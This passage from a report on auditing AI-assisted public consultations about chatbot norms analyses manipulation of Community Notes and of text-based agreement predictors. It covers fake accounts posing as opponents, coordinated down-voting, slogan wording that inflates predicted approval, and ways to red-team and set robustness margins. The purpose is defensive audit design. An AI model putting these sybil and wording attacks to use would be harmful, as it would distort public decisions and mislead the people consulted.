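The third rule would stop the "Not Helpful" trick in the table, but it would only raise the number of apparent opponents needed from three to four. The other two rules mainly catch accounts that attack many notes. A published note also attracts new ratings from real users, who may vote it down again. But the search for the best ratings was approximate, so some notes may need fewer ratings than it found. An attacker could also gain more influence per rating by first building up a record of harshness. The percentages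 describe only the formula and could be too high or too low for the whole system.

To counter such attacks, X now asks a sample of contributors to rate notes and recalculates each note's score from these solicited ratings. If the result differs too much from the score based on all ratings, X doesn't show the note. Most of an attacker's accounts won't be in the sample, so they can no longer help just by rating the target note. If X asked 1 percent of users, the attacker would need 100 times as many accounts, and the estimated cost would rise from about $30 to about $3,000. Selvam and colleagues give this reasoning but don't measure how many attacks the filter stops. The filter also can't restore a note that attackers voted down, because it can only hold notes back.

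Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes for X's parent company, xAI, and the first author was an intern there. They have an interest in presenting the problem as solved, so the claims about the safeguards deserve more caution than those about the attack, which anyone can rerun with the public code and data.

### Voting helpful notes down

The same method can also suppress notes, and Selvam and colleagues found that a handful of ratings could bring many published notes below the threshold. Truong and colleagues studied suppression by a cruder attacker, who rates good notes "Not Helpful" without disguising any viewpoints. Because nobody knows how helpful a real note is, they simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters whose true qualities they chose, and ran X's open-source algorithm on about 1.8 million simulated ratings.

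When the bad raters targeted notes from one side of the scale, the algorithm began to suppress more of those notes once about 5 percent of raters were bad. At about 20 percent, it published none of the helpful notes from that side. Notes from the other side were unaffected. If the honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one particular side, the share of bad raters needed to suppress 90 percent of the targeted notes fell as low as 5 percent. Bad raters who attacked all helpful notes, without coordinating, made the system fail completely at about 12 percent.

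X has a filter that removes raters whose ratings match the final outcome less than two thirds of the time. It caught most of the indiscriminate bad raters up to roughly that 12 percent, then failed abruptly because there were then enough of them to change the outcomes the filter checks ratings against. When the bad raters coordinated, most of the people the filter removed were honest. An organiser who screens out participants for disagreeing with the consensus could make the same mistake.

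These are simulations with invented raters, and the bad raters could recognise helpful notes perfectly. Even with no bad raters, the algorithm failed to publish 30 to 40 percent of helpful notes. Five percent of raters would be over 50,000 accounts on X, which has had more than a million raters, but only 50 in a process with 1,000 participants, so the percentages are more alarming for a small consultation on AI norms than for X.

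An attack on a single note can be much smaller. Indicator, a news site, reported that five accounts worked together during the 2024 UK election to remove notes from 84 posts by the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and other Conservative accounts. They voted down 97 percent of the corrective notes on those posts and wrote their own notes saying no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words. An unusually high proportion of the notes they targeted lost their "Helpful" status.

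Five ratings can matter when a typical note has a few dozen, so the claim is plausible. But it doesn't establish how many notes would have survived without the group, since notes also lose their status for other reasons and a prime minister's posts attract many partisan raters. Nobody knows who ran the accounts, and not all of their objections were wrong. The case is good evidence that people try this kind of manipulation, but weaker evidence of how well it works.

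### What carries over to a predictor that reads text

Systems that predict agreement share the central weakness, and the first phase, establishing a viewpoint, is easier. A rater on X has to rate many notes to do this, whereas a predictor like the one in the Habermas Machine works from a single paragraph. A language model can write that paragraph in the voice of any group, much as Westwood's survey agent could pose as a supporter of either party.

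The second phase is harder with a predictor. On X, an account that has posed as an opponent can rate the target note "Helpful". A predictor instead estimates the account's vote from the same text that places it in the opposing group, so the more convincingly the account writes like an opponent, the more likely the model is to predict that it disapproves. In the example with two groups of 500, 517 fake accounts were enough if the model predicted that all of them approve. If it predicts that 90 percent approve, the company needs 1,052, and at 80 percent no number is enough.

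A fake account can get around this by stating the exception: "I don't trust tech companies, but I'd like chatbots to remember my details." That works for a norm the company already has in mind, but much less well for one that the process drafts later. Blockers don't have this problem, because a fake account that writes like a typical opponent will get the low prediction they want. An auditor should therefore expect blocking to be the easier attack on a bridging rule with predicted votes, by a wider margin than the 61 and 517 fakes suggest.

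The percentages and the price from X don't carry over, since they depend on how many ratings a note has and what an account costs there. The "Not Helpful" trick comes from fitting a line, so it should be a concern only if the predictor uses a similar formula. Some predictors learn from everyone's ratings together. For those, an auditor testing whether fake accounts can promote a statement should include fake accounts that disapprove of it.

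X's remedy would have to change to work here. It works on X because the attacker's accounts are a tiny fraction of all contributors and concentrate on one note. In a process with a predictor, every account has a predicted vote on every norm, so the fake accounts are spread evenly across norms. If 517 of 1,517 participants are fake, about a third of a random sample of participants will be fake too. The sample has to come from outside the participant pool, as the human reference panel does, and its members have to rate the norms themselves. The process should also check for norms that fake accounts have blocked, as well as those they have promoted.

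Searching for accounts that behave alike would probably work less well in a consultation that runs once and collects a paragraph from each person than it does on X. Repeated attacks on X leave a record of shared ratings, and such a consultation would produce hardly any comparable evidence.

Organisers can stop fakes from forming a group of their own by working out the groups from verified people's answers alone, fixing them, and only then assigning everyone else to the nearest one. This removes an easy veto, but fakes can still pose as members of the existing groups, so the auditor has to test for that directly. The auditor can extend the test with invented profiles by writing some in the style of each group, then recording how many land in the intended group and how many of those are predicted to approve. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of fakes that would do what the attacker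 wants. A fake that lands in the intended group but isn't predicted to approve counts against the attacker, so the auditor should also rerun the consensus rule with all the fakes included.

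## What margin of safety an auditor should require

If the human reference panel has rated the final text of a norm, the organisers can go by that rating and ignore the prediction. But a process that scores 200 drafts can't put them all to a panel. For the others, the auditor has to estimate how much manipulation the predicted result could absorb before the decision changed, which is its *robustness margin*. It has a separate measure for each kind of attack:

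- The wording margin is the largest number of points that any wording in the search added to predicted approval without adding to real approval. The auditor measures it on test norms that the panel has rated.
- The duplicate margin is the largest change in predicted approval when the auditor adds near-duplicates and keeps the participants the same.
- The fake-participant margin is the smallest number of fake accounts that would flip the decision. It can also be given as a share of all accounts or as a cost.

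The auditor subtracts points from the prediction to allow for the effects of wording and duplicates. The margin for fake participants is a breaking point, like the Manipulation Resistance Score for Community Notes, which the auditor compares with the number of accounts that might be fake.

No official standard seems to set figures for any of these. NIST's classification of attacks and the STREAM reporting standard help an auditor describe a test, but they don't include a threshold for how much manipulation a result should withstand. The organisers have to choose the figures and justify them.

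### A worked audit

Suppose a norm needs 60 percent approval and is predicted to get 78 percent. On test norms, the worst wording added 9 points and near-duplicates added 3. The auditor corrects for fakes with the formula for genuine approval, $(q-f)/(1-f)$, which assumes that every fake approves.

| Step | If 5% of accounts are fake | If 20% are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted approval | 78% | 78% |
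| Subtract 9 points for wording | 69% | 69% |
| Correct for fakes | 67.4% | 61.3% |
| Subtract 3 points for duplicates | 64.4% | 58.3% |
| Decision at a 60% threshold | Passes | Fails |

The result flips when about 16 percent of the accounts are fake, or 163 in a pool of 1,000. If each account costs $18, the price of six months' phone service for an account on X, the attacker would pay about $2,900. Auditors should therefore report the cost as well as the share, because a share that sounds comfortably large may cost little to reach.

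The order of the steps can change whether the norm passes. The table assumes that the auditor measured the 9 points on the whole pool, including fake participants, and the 3 points on verified participants only. A slogan can't raise approval among fakes who already approve of every version, so a 9-point rise across a pool with 20 percent fakes means a rise of about 11 points among the genuine participants. If the auditor had measured both allowances on verified participants, the auditor would subtract both at the end, and the norm would pass with 60.5 percent even with 20 percent fakes. Auditors should report whose predictions each allowance describes.

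The example also assumes that the predictor is accurate on plain wording. If it overrates plainly worded norms by 2 points, the auditor has to subtract those too. Under a bridging rule that multiplies approval rates across groups, the auditor makes these deductions within each group, so their effect compounds. A norm with 90 percent approval in each of two groups scores 0.81, but subtracting 9 points from both groups lowers the score to 0.66.

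### Why the allowances may not add up

Subtracting a separate allowance for each attack assumes that the attacks flip different predicted votes, but they can flip some of the same ones. Suppose the slogan would flip 9 of every 100 predicted votes and the duplicates would flip 3. If those 3 are among the 9, the combined effect is 9 points, and subtracting 12 is too strict.

Attacks can also reinforce one another. Suppose a predictor gives each participant a 45 percent chance of approving and rounds every prediction to yes or no. A slogan that adds 3 percentage points to each chance changes no votes by itself, and neither do duplicates that add 3 points. Together they raise every chance to 51 percent, and predicted approval rises from zero to 100 percent. An auditor who tested the attacks separately would have set an allowance of zero for each.

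A combined attack can therefore have a larger or smaller effect than the sum. The sum is good enough for a first screening, but for a norm that matters, the auditor should also run a joint attack in which one team divides a single budget among wordings, copies and accounts. If the joint result is worse than the sum, the auditor should use the joint result.

### What design can guarantee

Some methods come with a proof, so part of the margin doesn't have to be found by testing. With perfect predictions, for example, generative social choice guarantees that if a large enough group would all rate some statement at level $\theta$ or higher, at least one member is assigned a statement they rate that highly. Boehmer and colleagues prove that if the predictor can be wrong by up to $\beta$ levels, the guaranteed rating falls to

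$$\theta - (2\beta + \delta)$$

where $\delta$ is the drafting model's own error in judging ratings. (Other drafting errors mean that the group also has to be larger to have a guarantee.) The predictor's error counts twice because it can underrate the statement that the group wants and overrate the one that the group gets. Boehmer and colleagues also prove that no algorithm relying on equally inaccurate answers can promise a smaller loss.

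$\beta$ is the maximum prediction error across every person and every statement the process allows, including statements an attacker has carefully tuned. An auditor can therefore infer almost nothing about $\beta$ from the average error of 0.93 points in the abortion pilot. If a slogan makes the predictor overrate a statement by three levels for even one person, $\beta$ is at least 3. The guarantee then permits a loss of six levels, the largest possible on a seven-level scale.

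In simulations with 60 artificial participants, the slates were much fairer than the guarantee required. Most of those simulations drew the errors at random, though, whereas an attacker would choose them deliberately. Boehmer and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no guarantee about the answers from GPT-4o, which they used for the predictions.

The same idea applies to a single norm. Suppose approval means a rating of at least 4 and the predictor is never wrong by more than one level. If the organisers count only participants with a predicted rating of 5 or more, at least that many participants actually approve. Organisers can also make $\beta$ easier to check by restricting what people may submit. A fixed form such as "A chatbot must [action] when [condition]" leaves little room for slogans and lets the auditor test a much larger share of the permitted statements.

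Strategyproof learning deals with people who misreport their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove a limit on how much anyone can gain by misreporting under their median method. Leaving out constants and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the possible outcomes, the limit is

$$\sqrt{d/n}$$

for $n$ comparisons per person and $d$ features that describe the answers. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the possible gain. The price is that the result may fall short of the best achievable average benefit, by up to roughly

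$$\sqrt{d/k} + k\sqrt{d/n}$$

where $k$ is the number of people. More people shrink the first term but enlarge the second. With 1,000 people and 10 features, the first term is 0.1. To get the second down to 0.1 as well, each person would have to make a billion comparisons.

These are worst-case limits with unknown constants, so the method might do far better in practice, but the proof gives no useful assurance for a public consultation of that size. The proof also assumes that people's preferences are a weighted sum of known features. It limits only what one person can gain from a false report, so an attacker with many accounts could still shift the median.

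### What a failed attack proves

A successful attack puts an upper limit on the margin of safety. If 40 fake accounts flip a decision, the margin is at most 40 accounts, however many other attacks failed. But an attack may fail only because the testers were unlucky or unskilled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no risks in such a test doesn't mean the risks are low, and that testers often miss flaws when they have limited access or resources.

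If none of $n$ patients suffers a side effect, medical researchers can put the upper 95 percent confidence limit on its true rate at about $3/n$. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this "rule of three", but also advises checking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. If an auditor tries 300 randomly chosen rewordings and none flips a decision, probably fewer than 1 percent of such rewordings would.

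That limit is much less reassuring than it sounds. If the true rate were 0.5 percent, a company that drafted 1,000 rewordings would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one that worked. The limit also doesn't cover wordings that a drafting model rarely produces but a directed search would find.

Counting the trials correctly is harder when the attacker adapts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that an expert who sends a hundred probes, each based on the last, has run one trial and not a hundred. A second trial means starting again with a different tester or random seed and no shared results. The same statistics then give much weaker limits:

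| Independent trials, all failed | Upper 95% limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 300 | 1% |

Even simple rewordings may not be independent. If the 300 rewordings consist of 25 versions of each of 12 norms, and results for the same norm have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 88 independent trials. The limit then rises from 1 percent to about 3.4 percent.

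Kaur nevertheless rejects the view that failed attacks are worthless. Their value depends on how well the method separates bad systems from good ones. Let $q_1$ be the chance that a campaign succeeds against a vulnerable predictor and $q_0$ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. A failure multiplies the odds that the predictor is vulnerable by

$$\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}$$

Starting from a 50 percent chance that the predictor is vulnerable, one failed campaign would have these effects:

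| Success against a vulnerable predictor | Success against an acceptable one | Chance of vulnerability after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 10% | 36% |
| 90% | 85% | 40% |

The last row describes a test that sets too low a bar for success, for example by counting any wording that adds a single point. Its success rate is high, but it hardly distinguishes good predictors from bad ones.

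To estimate $q_1$, the auditor needs a predictor with a known weakness. A colleague could alter a copy so that it adds 15 points to the predicted agreement for any norm containing the phrase "common-sense", then give it to the testers without telling them. If they find the weakness in only two of ten campaigns, their failure to find one in the real predictor is weak evidence that none exists. Planted weaknesses may be easier to find than natural ones, so even a high success rate probably overstates the testers' ability to find natural ones.

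Testers also have to adapt their attacks to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) reports that 12 published defences for language models all failed against stronger attacks designed with the defence in mind. Those defences were meant to stop people from extracting harmful content or planting instructions, so the failure rates don't apply to predicted approval. But an organiser could easily make the same mistake of testing with attacks that weren't adapted to the defence. For example, an organiser who filters out known slogans and then tests with the same slogans will get a perfect score.

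### Testing for an average loss

*Reward Auditor* is the closest existing tool for deciding whether a weakness in a scoring model is real and large enough to matter. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) applied it to 26 reward models. For pairs of answers, they measured each model's confidence in the one people preferred. Then they made one of ten kinds of change, such as adding typos to the question or replacing words in the answers with synonyms, and measured the confidence again.

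If a change had no systematic effect, each pair's confidence would be as likely to rise as to fall. The statistical test therefore flips the signs of the differences in confidence at random many times and counts how often the resulting average drop is at least as large as the observed one. A model fails if the drop is statistically significant and larger than a tolerance $m$. Because ten tests per model would produce some false alarms, a correction limits their expected share among the failures.

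Synonyms significantly lowered the confidence of 20 of the 26 models on chat questions. The models were much more robust on mathematics and code than on chat and safety, which is discouraging for norms because approving of a norm is a matter of opinion. Zang and colleagues also used ten of the reward models to train chatbots under altered conditions. Models that did worse in the audit tended to produce worse chatbots (a rank correlation of −0.88), so the audit seems to measure something that matters in practice.

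An auditor of predicted approval could borrow the paired design but should report the drop in approval points. The original measure divides the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences. On that measure, a steady loss of 1 point with a standard deviation of 2 counts as 0.5, while a loss of 5 points with a standard deviation of 20 counts as only 0.25, even though the 5-point loss is more likely to change a decision.

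An auditor should also reverse the burden of proof. Under *Reward Auditor*'s rule, a model passes unless the data show a significant loss, which makes a small test easy to pass. Suppose the estimated loss is 5 points, give or take 6. The model passes because the loss isn't significant, although the true loss could be 11 points. For a norm, the predictor should pass only if the upper end of that range is within the allowance. Zang and colleagues say that $m$ has no universal default and that users should set it for their own situation. Their test measures a typical loss, because the changes it uses are ordinary variations, so it can't replace a search for the worst loss.

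### What election audits add

Election researchers have a precise version of the robustness margin, called the margin of victory. *Estimating the Margin of Victory of an Election using Sampling* (2015) defines it as the smallest number of votes that would have to change to alter the outcome. *Robustness of Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules* (2026) treats adding, removing and swapping approvals separately, and also covers the chance that random changes alter the result.

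These distinctions greatly change the safety margin for the norm with 78 percent predicted approval. In a pool of 1,000, an opponent who can alter predictions has to turn 181 approvals into disapprovals to bring the norm below 60 percent. An opponent who can only add disapproving accounts needs 301. Random errors by the predictor would have to reverse about 320 answers, because some of the errors cancel. A result can therefore look safe against ordinary noise and still be fairly easy to attack.

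Election officials also check close results more thoroughly. In a risk-limiting audit, they compare a random sample of paper ballots with the reported outcome and keep sampling until the evidence for that outcome is strong enough or they have counted every ballot by hand. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) defines these audits by the guarantee that if the reported outcome is wrong, the audit has at least a $1-\alpha$ chance of correcting it, where $\alpha$ is the risk limit. The audit checks who won, not the exact totals. According to Verified Voting's *What is a risk-limiting audit?*, this saves work because officials can check fewer ballots when the margin is wide.

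A panel could work the same way. The auditor starts by assuming that real approval is below the threshold, then adds randomly chosen panel members until their ratings rule that out. With a 60 percent threshold and a 5 percent risk limit, a well-tuned sequential test needs about 40 people on average to confirm a norm with 78 percent real approval, and about 570 to confirm one with 65 percent. Organisers could then use small panels for many popular norms and save large ones for close decisions.

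Unlike election officials, who can count all the ballots if they are still unsure, auditors have no complete record of the public's true opinion of a norm. Organisers could ask every participant to vote on the final text, which would remove the predictor's errors but still count the fake participants' votes. Paper ballots don't expose ineligible voters either, since a fake voter's ballot looks like any other.

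### Running the audit

The auditor should have at least as much access as the strongest attacker in the threat model. In practice, that means a private copy of the exact predictor, the participants' data under a confidentiality agreement, and no query limit beyond the planned budgets.

The auditor and the organisers should fix the budgets, the allowances and the pass mark before the first query. Attempts at manipulation succeed more often with a larger search budget, so an auditor working for the company could stop early and report a small wording margin, while one working for its opponents could keep searching to report a larger one. Kaur recommends publishing the decision criteria in advance for the same reason.

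Norms that are hard to reverse need stricter margins. If a norm lets chatbots share personal details with advertisers, nobody can take those details back after people change their minds, whereas a norm about how formally a chatbot should write can be changed next month. Kaur's method uses this difference to set a standard of evidence. If wrongly accepting a system does $L$ times as much harm as an unnecessary delay, the odds that the system is unsafe should be no higher than 1 to $L$.

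Suppose the odds that the predictor is vulnerable start even, and each failed campaign divides them by 9, as in the first row of the table of campaigns. For the norm about formality, $L$ might be 3, and one failed campaign is enough. For the norm about advertisers, $L$ might be 100, and the auditor needs three independent failed campaigns. The values of $L$ are judgements, but writing them down lets other people dispute them.

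An audit applies only to the version that the auditor tested. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), the success rate of attacks on a chatbot rose from 2.7 to 8.2 percent after a minor update. Organisers should therefore repeat the audit whenever they change the underlying model, its prompt or the consensus rule. Rerunning the old attack texts takes little effort and is a useful first check, but the auditor also needs to search for new attacks, because the change may have created new weaknesses.

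Monitoring can help between audits. Truong and colleagues note that coordinated rating is partly detectable because it reduces the number of published notes from the targeted side. Organisers could track how often norms from each side pass, although a real change in opinion would look similar.

The published report should include the threat model, the budgets, the number of independent campaigns, the success rate on planted weaknesses, and the raw counts behind each percentage. It should also include every attack that worked, once the organisers have fixed the problem.

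The question of how much of the system to publish is more contentious. The open code and ratings that let Selvam and colleagues measure the weaknesses of Community Notes also let an attacker train a model at almost no cost, and they see no way to make this much more expensive without giving up transparency. X added its defence before the study came out and included it in the public code. Polis data are also partly open, and Boehmer and colleagues used a published conversation from Bowling Green, Kentucky. An auditor could use such data to calculate how many accounts it would take to flip a group-aware result.

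For AI norms, the best compromise is probably to publish the consensus rule, the threshold and the audit plan from the start, but to withhold the participants' profiles from everyone except independent auditors until after the decision. The rule is easy to guess, and the public has a right to know it. The profiles are the most private part of the data and would help an attacker copy the predictor.

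### Do high margins protect the status quo?

With the allowances in the worked audit, a norm needs predicted approval of about 74 percent to pass if 5 percent of accounts are fake, and about 79 percent if 20 percent are, although the official threshold is 60 percent. A norm that 65 percent of people support would fail even if the predictor estimated its support correctly. A wide margin therefore favours current practice, as a supermajority rule does.

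Meir and colleagues show that three genuine supporters of a change can outvote two fake voters who oppose it under majority rule, but that it takes 19 under a rule requiring more than 90 percent support.

The objection is right if norms that miss the margin are rejected. But a wide margin of doubt is a reason to collect better evidence, and it applies in both directions because opponents can manipulate predictions too. If the same allowances are made for opponents trying to block a norm, with 5 percent fakes who all disapprove, the organisers can conclude that real approval is under 60 percent only when predicted approval is below about 45 percent. They could then adopt norms above 74 percent, reject those below 45 percent, and send the rest to a panel. The norm with 65 percent real support would pass after an average of about 570 people had rated it.

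This costs money, and many contested norms will fall in the middle. Delay also favours whoever benefits from current practice, so the organisers should set a deadline for the panel and decide in advance what applies until then. The more reversible option is usually better, even if it differs from current practice. For example, while a panel considers data retention, chatbots could store personal details but not use them, which keeps both outcomes possible.

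Better recruitment lowers the share of possible fakes, which reduces the correction needed. Meir and colleagues also find that random selection can balance safety (resisting fakes) and liveness (allowing change) very well even when few people vote, provided that everyone else delegates their vote to the active voter whose views are closest to their own. A preference predictor similarly fills in for people who haven't rated a norm, but those people never chose the model as their delegate.
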